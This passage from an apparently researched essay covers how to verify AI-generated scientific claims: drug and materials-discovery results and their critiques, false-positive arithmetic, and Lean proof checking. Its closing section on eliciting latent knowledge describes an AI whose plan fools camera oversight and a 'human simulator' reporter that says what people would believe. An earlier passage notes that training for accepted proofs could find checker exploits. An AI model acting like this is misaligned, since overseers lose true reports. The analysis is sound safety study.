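Newer reviews have not found higher success rates in later trials. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, report that AI may shorten the early search for targets and compounds by 30–70%, but put the overall chance of approval at 8–12%, the same as for other drugs. In October 2026, Stańczak and Niazi wrote that AI had not yet reduced the failure rate of drugs in trials.

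So few AI drugs have completed Phase 3 that these comparisons cannot rule out a substantial improvement. For a rough estimate, take the success rates from Jayatunga and colleagues and assume that 56.3% of drugs pass Phase 3, as Singhera and colleagues found for cancer. The overall chance would be

$$0.875 \times 0.40 \times 0.563 \approx 0.20.$$

That would be about twice the usual rate. But the Phase 2 interval runs from 12% to 74%, so the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 36%. The early count is therefore compatible with anything from no improvement to a threefold one.

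### Can a drug work for the wrong reason?

A drug can work even when the explanation of how it works is wrong, and this happens with conventional drugs too. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) studied cancer drugs that were supposed to work by blocking particular proteins. In *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs undergoing clinical trials*, they used CRISPR to remove those proteins from cancer cells. The cells grew normally, and the drugs killed them just as effectively as before, so the drugs must have been acting on something else.

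For one of the drugs, OTS964, the researchers then found the real target by growing resistant cells and looking for mutations, much as others later did with enterololin. The mutations pointed to CDK11, a protein that many cancers need to grow. OTS964 did kill cancer cells in laboratory assays, but the published explanation of how it did so was wrong. If the drug had succeeded in Phase 3, patients would have benefited, and people might have taken its success as proof of the wrong target.

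A drug's success still counts for something as evidence about its mechanism, and a calculation with invented numbers shows roughly how much. Suppose researchers give a proposed mechanism a 30% chance of being right. A drug succeeds 40% of the time if the mechanism is right, and 10% of the time if it is wrong, because it happens to work in another way. After a success, the chance that the mechanism is right becomes

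$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.63.$$

Suppose researchers, instead of running a trial, alter the target so the drug can no longer bind to it, and the drug stops working. If this would happen 80% of the time when the proposed mechanism is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong, the result raises the chance that the mechanism is right from 30% to about 87%. A laboratory experiment can therefore reveal more about why a drug works than a trial with thousands of patients, although only the trial can show that the drug helps patients.

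To test whether rentosertib works by blocking TNIK, researchers could develop a chemically different drug that also blocks it. Two unrelated molecules are unlikely to share the same side targets, so if both protected patients' lungs, TNIK would be the most likely reason. This would confirm the biological claim but would not show why the AI chose TNIK. It might have done so because of TNIK's role in scarring, or because papers about scarring often mention similar proteins. To find out, researchers would have to examine the model, for example by removing those papers from its data and checking whether it still ranked TNIK highly.

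## What does the record of AI materials prediction confirm?

Chemists can test a predicted material much faster than a predicted drug. They mix powders, heat them for a few hours and examine what forms. Since 2023, AI systems have proposed hundreds of thousands of new crystals, and a robotic laboratory has tried to make some of them. Working out what the laboratory made, and whether anyone had made it before, has been harder.

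### When is a crystal stable?

The usual prediction is that a crystal is stable, meaning that no mixture of competing compounds with the same atoms has lower energy. Researchers estimate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of electrons. A compound's formation energy is its energy minus the energies of its pure elements, usually given in electronvolts (eV) per atom.

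Take two invented elements, A and B, whose formation energies are zero by definition, and a known compound AB at −0.40 eV per atom. A program proposes a new compound, A₃B, at −0.15 eV per atom. Four atoms of A₃B could instead become two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, which has two atoms. The two energies are

$$4 \times (-0.15) = -0.60 \text{ eV}, \qquad 2 \times 0 + 2 \times (-0.40) = -0.80 \text{ eV}.$$

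The mixture is lower by 0.20 eV, or 0.05 eV per atom, so A₃B should break down. On a graph of formation energy against the share of B, the stable compounds form a lower boundary called the convex hull, and A₃B lies 0.05 eV per atom above it. This result depends on the energy of AB as much as on that of A₃B. If DFT had wrongly put AB at −0.25 eV per atom, the mixture would have an energy of only −0.50 eV and A₃B would look stable.

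The calculation describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero. It does not show whether a chemist can make the crystal, because the ingredients may first form a different material and stay that way. A crystal above the hull can also last a very long time, as diamond does even though graphite has lower energy.

The most troublesome omission is disorder. In many crystals, two similar elements share the same set of positions at random. DFT needs a definite atom in each position, so databases of calculated structures usually contain ordered versions of such crystals. Heat favours the random version. If two elements share a set of positions equally, random mixing lowers the free energy by $k_B T \ln 2$ per position, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature. At 1,000°C this is about 0.076 eV. In MgTi₂NiO₆, magnesium and nickel are two of every ten atoms, so mixing them lowers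 the free energy by about 0.015 eV per atom. The disordered crystal should form unless the ordered arrangement is lower in energy by more than that.

### GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals

In November 2023, Merchant and Cubuk announced in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that Google DeepMind's GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of which they called stable. The researchers generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals and by trying random arrangements of atoms for promising formulas. A graph neural network then predicted which candidates would have low energy. According to Graphcore Research's *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery*, the researchers checked the selected candidates with density functional theory (DFT) and used the results as training data for the next round.

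All 2.2 million crystals lay below the hull of previously known materials. But adding one new compound lowers the hull, which can leave other new compounds above it. About 380,000 remained on the updated hull. Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's researchers, later put the number above 400,000.

DFT supplied both the training data and the final check, so the check shows that the network can predict DFT's results, but not that those results are right. If DFT is wrong about a family of compounds, the network can learn the error and the DFT check will then confirm it, just as a game engine can't be used to find errors that it makes every time.

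Synthesis by other laboratories is better evidence. The GNoME researchers reported that others had independently made 736 of the stable structures. That is about 0.2% of the list, but nobody had tried to make most of the others, so it is not a success rate. Chemists seldom publish failed attempts, and they tend to try compounds similar to ones they know. The 736 matches show that GNoME can find real crystals, but not how many of its other predictions are wrong.

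Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, searched GNoME's database of 384,870 stable structures for entries that were credible, novel and useful. They picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for each. One entry also placed hafnium and zirconium in separate positions, although elements so alike would almost certainly mix. With a sample of only ten, the true share of entries with a known counterpart could be as low as 69%. A new composition can also count as a discovery even if its structure is familiar.

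The whole database shows signs of the same problem. Giving similar atoms separate positions lowers a crystal's symmetry. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which make up about 35% of its entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. In the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which collects mainly experimental structures, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one, and it makes up about 1% of entries. Cheetham and Seshadri attribute most of the difference to calculations that give atoms separate positions when they would mix in reality.

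Cheetham and Seshadri also questioned how useful the list was. More than 41,000 entries, about 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium-227. Nobody had shown that any of the crystals did anything useful, so they preferred to call them proposed compounds rather than materials. However, they found the overall compositions credible and the basic approach sound, and expected some of the entries to be novel.

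### The A-Lab's robot and its X-ray reader

Researchers in Berkeley built the A-Lab to make predicted materials with little human help. According to Berkeley Lab, they tested it using data from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, and some of GNoME's computations. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe the process in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. They chose targets that DFT placed on the hull or less than 0.01 eV per atom above it and that were expected to survive in air. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and measured the product by X-ray diffraction. If the target made up no more than half of the product, another program proposed a new recipe.

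A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The A-Lab's neural network compared each measured pattern with simulated patterns of known compounds and of the target. A second program then performed Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one.

The paper first appeared as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* and reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The lab had no measured diffraction pattern for any target, so the researchers simulated each pattern from the same ordered structure used in the DFT stability prediction. If the powder held a disordered crystal with almost the same pattern, the network could misidentify it as the target. When the automatic fit was poor and the researchers suspected disorder,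 they manually fitted a disordered version of the target and counted a match as a success.

The researchers could have measured this risk with a null control, by giving the X-ray reader samples of known disordered compounds and counting how often it identified them as new ordered ones.

Some of the lab's failures were more informative than its successes because they exposed errors in DFT. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists have often made LaMnO₃, but DFT put it 0.12 eV per atom above the hull. The target had looked stable because DFT overestimated the energy of the competing compound, LaMnO₃, as with AB in the example above. Szymanski and colleagues attribute two more of the lab's 17 failures to similar errors and 11 others to slow reactions.

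The experiment was a weak test of the stability calculation. Almost all the targets had similar, favourable energies, and within that narrow range Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relationship between energy and success. They did not include targets well above the hull for comparison, so we cannot tell from the success rate how much the calculation helped.

### What had the A-Lab made?

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray patterns of 43 products, including seven partial successes and two compounds that the lab had made only with human help. They found problems with 35 of the 36 products classed as full successes, and some had several.

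| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to identify the product | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A known disordered version existed, and nothing showed the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

In some cases, the pattern contradicted the prediction. The ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄ should produce an extra peak at about 21.1°, and the measured pattern had none. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide can mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms changes almost in a straight line from one to the other. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so a random mixture with three parts magnesium to one part nickel should have a width of

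$$0.75 \times 4.214 + 0.25 \times 4.172 \approx 4.203 \text{ ångströms}.$$

The A-Lab's own fit gave 4.203. The product had the intended ingredients in the intended proportions, but it was a random mixture of a kind chemists had studied for years.

Other X-ray patterns could not show whether the product was ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered forms of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain this product as a known disordered compound plus leftover tin oxide. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would distinguish the two forms is at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

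Leeman and colleagues concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They accepted that it had made three of its targets, but other researchers had already reported all three. Leeman's team had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs without knowing the instrument's settings, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. But their argument does not require perfect fits, because anyone who claims a new compound has to show that it explains the data better than known compounds do. A good fit to the new compound alone cannot show this.

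According to Leeman and colleagues, the Berkeley group replied that the A-Lab did not match human standards but offered "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made". The group also said that "novel" meant new to the A-Lab. By January 2026, Nature had published an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues accept that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty and explain that the materials were not necessarily new to science. They replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's title and removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

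The correction did not accept that the robot had mostly failed to make its targets. Szymanski and colleagues refitted the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the results. They confirmed 36 of the 40 remaining successes and found the other four inconclusive, so the paper now reports 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 products that Leeman and colleagues classed as full successes.)

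Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as making a target material. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version as a success, but Leeman and colleagues do not, because the ordering of atoms can affect properties such as magnetism and conductivity. The correction supports the claim that the robot often produced materials with the intended elements in roughly the intended structure. It does not confirm the predicted ordering, and where two elements scatter X-rays almost equally, refitting the same X-ray data cannot confirm it.

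### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

Microsoft's MatterGen starts with a random arrangement of atoms and gradually refines it into a crystal with a requested property. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) counts a crystal as stable if it is no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, a much looser limit than the A-Lab's. The invented A₃B would meet it. Of 1,024 generated crystals, 75% were stable by this standard when compared with a large collection of known and calculated materials, but only 3% were below the hull.

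To test MatterGen in the laboratory, the researchers used it to generate crystals with particular values of bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression. They filtered the results to 75 candidates, and experts picked four to make. One attempt succeeded, and the researchers identified the product as a disordered version of the predicted TaCr₂O₆.

The target bulk modulus was 200 gigapascals (GPa), and DFT predicted 222 for this crystal. The researchers did not measure it directly. They pressed a small tip into the sample to find its Young's modulus $E$, or stiffness when stretched, and converted the result with

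$$K = \frac{E}{3(1-2\nu)},$$

where $K$ is the bulk modulus and $\nu$ describes how much a material narrows when stretched. Four measurements gave an average of 158 GPa and a maximum of 169. Zeni and colleagues preferred the maximum because the sample probably contained gaps, and so reported a result within 20% of the target. The average is 21% below it. They also took $\nu = 0.30$ from DFT, so the measurement was not fully independent of the prediction. If the true value were 0.25, the estimate of 169 would fall to 135.

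*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that the compound was not new. Chemists had reported a tantalum chromium oxide with the same disordered structure in 1971. That oxide contains equal amounts of the two metals, whereas MatterGen's formula has twice as much chromium as tantalum. Juelsholt refitted the published X-ray pattern and found that tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms, closer to the known compound's 50% than to the intended 33%.

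The two fits differ partly because Zeni and colleagues' model had atoms that did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and can distort the estimated composition. Juelsholt's fit needed an assumption about the X-ray instrument, and he accepts that his composition may also be wrong. But he still estimated a tantalum share of 41% when he assumed much weaker vibration.

Zeni and colleagues had tried to prevent this kind of mistake by adding 117,652 disordered structures to their reference collection and developing a program to match ordered crystals with disordered ones. The collection included the known oxide, but the program did not flag the new one as a match. This may be because the proportions of the metals differ, and Juelsholt also blames the many ways of describing the same repeating unit.

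Nobody had reported the exact 1:2 ratio before, so the prediction was new in a narrow sense. Juelsholt would count a new ratio within a known series as a discovery if it had better properties, but the known oxide has a reported bulk modulus of 181 GPa, above even the best estimate for MatterGen's compound. He did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publication. Microsoft's undated *MatterGen* page describes the compound as novel. Among MatterGen's other published compounds, Juelsholt could identify only some iron oxides as probable versions of known materials, and Zeni and colleagues had already pointed those out.

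### Three errors that need different checks

| Error | Example | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating an approximate calculation as the truth | La₅Mn₅O₁₆ looked stable because DFT misjudged LaMnO₃ | Try to make the compound, and recalculate its competitors with a better method |
| Using a check that shares the predictor's assumptions | The A-Lab compared its products with the ordered structures that DFT had assumed | Test the X-ray reader on known disordered samples, and use other measurements such as neutron diffraction |
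| Calling a known material new | MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide belongs to a series known since 1971 | Compare the product with all known compounds and mixtures of the same elements |

Passing one of these checks does not make up for failing another. A purer sample of MatterGen's oxide would let chemists measure its composition better, but they would still have to search the literature to find out whether the oxide was new. A new, correctly identified compound can also lie above the hull, and then its existence doesn't show that DFT's stability prediction was right.

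### What have the latest results confirmed?

MatterGen can lead chemists to a real crystal with roughly the stiffness they requested, as it did in one of four attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 81%, and experts chose the four candidates, so the rate may not apply to MatterGen's proposals in general. MatterGen also generated more than 2,000 structures that experiments had already verified but that were missing from its training data. This is stronger evidence that it can propose crystals that exist, but it does not show what share of its unfamiliar proposals chemists could make.

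Schlesinger and Bartel (2026) used successful recipes to estimate how far above the hull a material can lie before synthesis becomes unlikely. They then calculated energies for thousands of hypothetical materials to assess other models that predict whether chemists can make a compound. A limit based on real syntheses is easier to justify than a round number such as 0.1 eV. But the energies came from CHGNet, a neural network trained on DFT results, so they can contain both DFT's errors and CHGNet's own. Successful recipes also can't be used to count the compounds within the limit that chemists tried and failed to make.

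The A-Lab is still running, and Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that it now has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments. If the agent mistakes a known disordered compound for a new one, the mistake can affect later recipes as well as the final count of new compounds. Researchers could measure how often the agent makes this mistake by including samples whose identity they already know.

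## When a model proposes thousands of claims, how many of those that pass a test are false?

A model can propose claims much faster than people can check them. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI-generated hypotheses are already straining the methods scientists use to check them. Researchers therefore tend to run a quick test on every candidate and study only those that pass. If few of the candidates are true, most of those that pass can be false, even when the test is fairly good.

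### Three numbers

Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates that are true, $s$ the share of true candidates that pass the test (its sensitivity), and $f$ the share of false candidates that pass (its false-positive rate). True claims that pass make up $\pi s$ of all candidates, and false claims that pass make up $(1-\pi)f$. The share of accepted claims that are true is therefore

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

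Suppose a model proposes 10,000 early signs of heart failure, of which 1% are real. The test passes 80% of the real ones and 5% of the others.

| | Candidates | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100 | 80 |
| False | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 |

Only 80 of the 575 accepted claims are true, so about 86% are false. This is consistent with a 5% false positive rate, because that rate is the percentage of all the false claims tested that pass.

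The same calculation is simpler in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by $s/f$, which is 16 here, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 16:99. About one in nine of OpenAI's designed proteins bound its target. If candidate claims were true at that rate, a pass would raise the odds from 1:8 to 2:1, and two-thirds of the accepted claims would be true.

Researchers can estimate $s$ and $f$ by testing known genuine candidates and null controls, but they seldom know $\pi$. In principle they can work it out from the share of all candidates that pass, $a$, since

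$$\pi = \frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

With $a = 5.75\%$, this correctly gives 1%. But the answer depends heavily on $f$. Only 5% of the accepted claims would be true if the false-positive rate were actually 5.5%, compared with 23% if it were 4.5%. Researchers would need about 7,300 null controls to estimate $f$ to within half a percentage point, and even then the controls might be easier to reject than the model's false claims.

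### What a second test adds

Suppose researchers put the 575 accepted claims through a second test with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. If its errors are independent of the first test's, 64 of the 80 true claims and about 25 of the 495 false ones pass, and the share that are true rises to 72%. But the two tests together reject 36 of the 100 real signs.

Independence here means that a false claim that passed the first test is no more likely than any other false claim to pass the second, and likewise for true claims. If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes all 575 claims again. If only some of the mistakes overlap, more false claims still pass than if the tests were independent. The third row of this table shows the result if a fifth of the 495 false claims have a flaw that neither test can detect.

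| Second test | True claims left | False claims left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Independent errors | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| A fifth of the false claims fool both tests | 64 | 119 | 35% |
| Same errors | 80 | 495 | 14% |

New patients from the same twelve hospitals, for example, would provide only a partly independent test of the mottling claim, because their images would come from the same scanners.

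### Choosing the best-looking results

Another option is to keep only the claims with the highest scores. This works well against chance but can make systematic errors worse.

Suppose that scores in the first test average zero for false claims and 2.5 for true claims, both with a standard deviation of 1. A minimum score of about 1.64 then passes 5% of false claims and 80% of true ones, as before. Now suppose that 50 of the 9,900 false claims depend on a shortcut, such as a scanner setting, that raises their average score to 4.

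| Minimum score | True claims | False by chance | False because of the shortcut | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 80 | 493 | 50 | 13% |
| 3 | 31 | 13 | 42 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 8 | 7% |

Raising the minimum score to 3 removes nearly all the chance results, but raising it to 5 also removes nearly all the true claims, and most of what remains comes from the shortcut. A claim with a very high score can therefore deserve more suspicion than one with a good score, if researchers know that shortcuts can produce stronger signals than real effects.

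Selection also inflates the scores of true claims. All true claims average 2.5, but those that score above 3 average about 3.6, because many of them passed partly by luck. Researchers can correct this by measuring the selected claims again on new data. The shortcut claims will keep their high scores unless the new data lack the shortcut.

### What a random audit proves

If researchers have a slow but reliable way to check a claim, they don't need to know $\pi$, $s$ or $f$. They can check a random sample of the accepted claims and count how many are false. In the first example, a sample of 30 would contain about 26 false claims, enough to show that most of the accepted claims were false.

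Showing that a list is good takes more work. Suppose researchers check 300 claims at random from a long list and find no errors. If 1% of the list were false, the chance of this would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. More generally, if $n$ random checks find no errors, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$.

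This limit applies only to the population that the researchers sampled, taken as a whole. If 5% of the claims concern a rare disease, a sample of 300 will include only about 15 of them, and finding no errors in 15 checks is consistent with an error rate as high as 18% in that group. The limit also doesn't cover claims that a newer version of the model proposes later, and it assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they miss one error in five, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%. If they miss every error of a certain kind, the audit puts no limit on how common those errors are.

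Auditing the rejected claims is much less efficient. The first test rejected 20 true claims along with 9,405 false ones, so 300 random checks would more likely than not miss all the true ones.

### What if the model learns from the claims it accepts?

These calculations treat the list of candidates as fixed. In practice, developers may train a model on the claims that pass and then ask it for more. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses this loop mathematically. In each round, the model generates candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the developers add the accepted ones to a collection and retrain the model on it.

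Let $M$ be the probability that the model's next candidate is true and new, and $U$ the probability that it is false. The rest of the time, it repeats a true claim already in the collection. If the verifier accepts true claims at rate $r$ and false ones at rate $\delta$, the share of new additions that are false is approximately

$$\frac{\delta U}{rM + \delta U}.$$

This is the earlier calculation in another form. With $M = 1\%$, $U = 99\%$, $r = 80\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, 86% of accepted claims are false. The approximation assumes that the model rarely proposes the same new truth twice in one round, and it counts a false claim again each time the verifier accepts it.

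As the model finds the easier truths, $M$ falls. Suppose nine-tenths of its true proposals are now repeats, so that $M = 0.1\%$. The same verifier now produces additions that are 98% false. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. To keep the false share of new additions at or below a chosen limit $c$, the false-positive rate must satisfy

$$\delta \le \frac{rM}{U} \cdot \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

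If researchers tolerate half the additions being false, the limit is 0.8% in the first case and 0.08% in the second. The verifier has to become ten times as strict when true discoveries are hardest to find. If the model produced fewer false candidates as it improved, the verifier would need a smaller increase in strictness, because $U$ would fall too.

Avestimehr and colleagues also prove that the loop will eventually find every truth in a finite domain, without any errors, if four conditions hold:

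- the collection never loses a true claim
- the model keeps proposing each undiscovered truth often enough
- the verifier always has at least some minimum chance of accepting it
- the verifier never accepts anything false.

The second condition can fail even if the model has some chance of proposing each truth in every round. Suppose the model makes one proposal per round, and its chance of proposing a particular truth starts at 1% and halves each round. Those chances add up to only 2% over all rounds, so the model will probably never propose that truth.

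Retraining can cause this kind of decline. If each round makes the model 10% more likely to propose an accepted claim, relative to an undiscovered one, that relative likelihood grows about 117-fold after 50 rounds. A false claim that passes the test can gain the same advantage and affect what the model proposes later. Avestimehr and colleagues show that developers can limit the distortion by pulling the model back towards a fixed starting distribution in each round. The model can then still find undiscovered truths, except those that the starting distribution excludes, but this doesn't remove false claims from the collection.

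Even when the loop works, each new discovery can take more candidates than the last. If some truths turn up far more often than others, following a power law with exponent $\alpha > 1$, the number of candidates needed for $D$ distinct discoveries grows in proportion to $D^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, ten times as many discoveries require about 100 times as many candidates. This assumes that a steady share of the candidates are true and that the verifier keeps accepting the true ones.

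NOVA is a theory of a simplified loop, not a measurement of any real one, and its guarantee of complete discovery puts no limit on how long that would take. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model correlated errors, which is a serious gap given how much a small overlap between tests can matter. Their measure of how much human experts help counts only true discoveries. A reviewer who approved everything would therefore be credited with a 1.25-fold improvement for raising the acceptance of true claims from 80% to 100%, despite also accepting every false claim.

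### Machine-checked proof

Avestimehr and colleagues treat formal mathematics as the case where $\delta = 0$. If a test never passes a false claim, every accepted claim is true, even if only one candidate in a million is true. Researchers can then let a model attempt thousands of proofs and keep the ones that pass.

Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, comes close to this ideal. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether the proof's author is trustworthy or how many failed attempts came first.

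In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal model. The model also wrote a Lean proof for each, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not reported how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. That number would help show how capable the model is, but it doesn't affect whether the ten theorems are true.

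The next release was much larger and less uniform. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the manuscripts to an internal model. The company withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena.

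The three withdrawals out of 722 include only mistakes that someone noticed within a day, so the true error rate may be higher than 0.4%. An audit would give a better estimate. If referees checked a random sample of 60 from the roughly 400 manuscripts without code and found them all correct, the error rate among those 400 would probably be below 5%. The referees would also have to watch for manuscripts that share an argument, since one mistake can invalidate several.

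### What can still go wrong with the checker

A proof checker is a program, so a bug can make it accept an invalid proof. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture, which the proof checker Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. The developers received a report three days later and released a fix within an hour.

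Separately written checkers offer some protection because disagreements between them can expose bugs (Lean, 2026). One such checker, nanoda, did not have the kernel's bug. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains that Kumar could write a false proof that exploited both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. The earlier calculation for independent tests assumes that false claims pass both tests only by coincidence. That assumption fails when someone searches for a false claim that passes both, and training a model to get its proofs accepted could produce the same kind of search.

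*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that human and AI reviewers could see that the Collatz proof was a cheat. Its contributors disagree about whether a false proof will get past both kinds of reviewer within a year.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones and describes a series of increasingly strict checks. One lists the axioms a proof uses, which reveals any unproved step. In the strictest, someone writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. A program called comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement, and can use more than one checker to do so. This still assumes that the checkers do not all fail on the same proof and that the trusted file contains the right statement.

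### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses what mathematicians meant. Xena gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. The Lean version looks right, but it is false because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

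That mistake would do little harm, because Lean would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone formalises the theorem about hyperbolic knots but defines "hyperbolic" so strictly that no knot qualifies. Lean will accept a proof that every hyperbolic knot has the required property, since there are no knots for which it could fail, but mathematicians will learn nothing from the theorem.

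The code may also prove a different result from the one in the paper's title. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and estimates that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary of the main result. OpenAI had not said that the code always covered the main result. In November, Xena reported that people had not yet done all the recommended checks on many of the papers, though the blog's author had no reason to expect failures.

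A similar gap appeared in December 2026, when OpenAI posted six papers arguing that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere has the sphere's standard smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) cites a public build report according to which Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, and one is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, a stronger result that needs its own proof.

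People usually have to read far less than the whole proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the theorem itself takes only a few lines to state. Xena reports that checking the proof required a computer with 96 cores. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard mathematics library just to state the conjecture.

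The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. It considers the successful proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false. But this argument is probabilistic, so the kernel can't check it.

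Stating claims correctly is much harder outside mathematics. Cornelio and colleagues point out that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to derive claims from, and that translating an informal claim into formal language can introduce errors. Lean could check that a conclusion about heart failure follows from a set of assumptions about inflammation, but researchers would still have to use patient data to check whether those assumptions are true.

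## Can a model be trained to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer?

Neither patient data nor any experiment we could run would settle some questions. A model may still have worked out the answer to make its predictions, so the obvious approach is to ask it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a way to train a model so that its answers to such questions reflect what it knows, a problem they called ELK.

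### Two reporters that agree in training

Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. The system contains a prediction model that takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they rate highest. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the footage. A plan that put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera would get a high rating even if a thief then took the real one.

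The model has to account for the picture to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, so in this limited sense it knows about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that draws on the model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

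At least two different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. The direct translator puts the model's own representation of the diamond's location into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from seeing the actions and the predicted footage.

| Case | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: no theft | In the room | In the room | In the room |
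| Training: theft in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Later: theft behind a picture | Gone | Gone | In the room |

If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores, so more cases of this kind would not distinguish them. If people make a mistake that the human simulator can predict, it repeats the mistake and gets the better score.

### Better labels and simpler reporters

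One remedy is to collect labels from someone who knows more than the onlookers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the onlookers, and then labels the footage. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an onlooker checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this onlooker gets the answer wrong, and training penalizes it.

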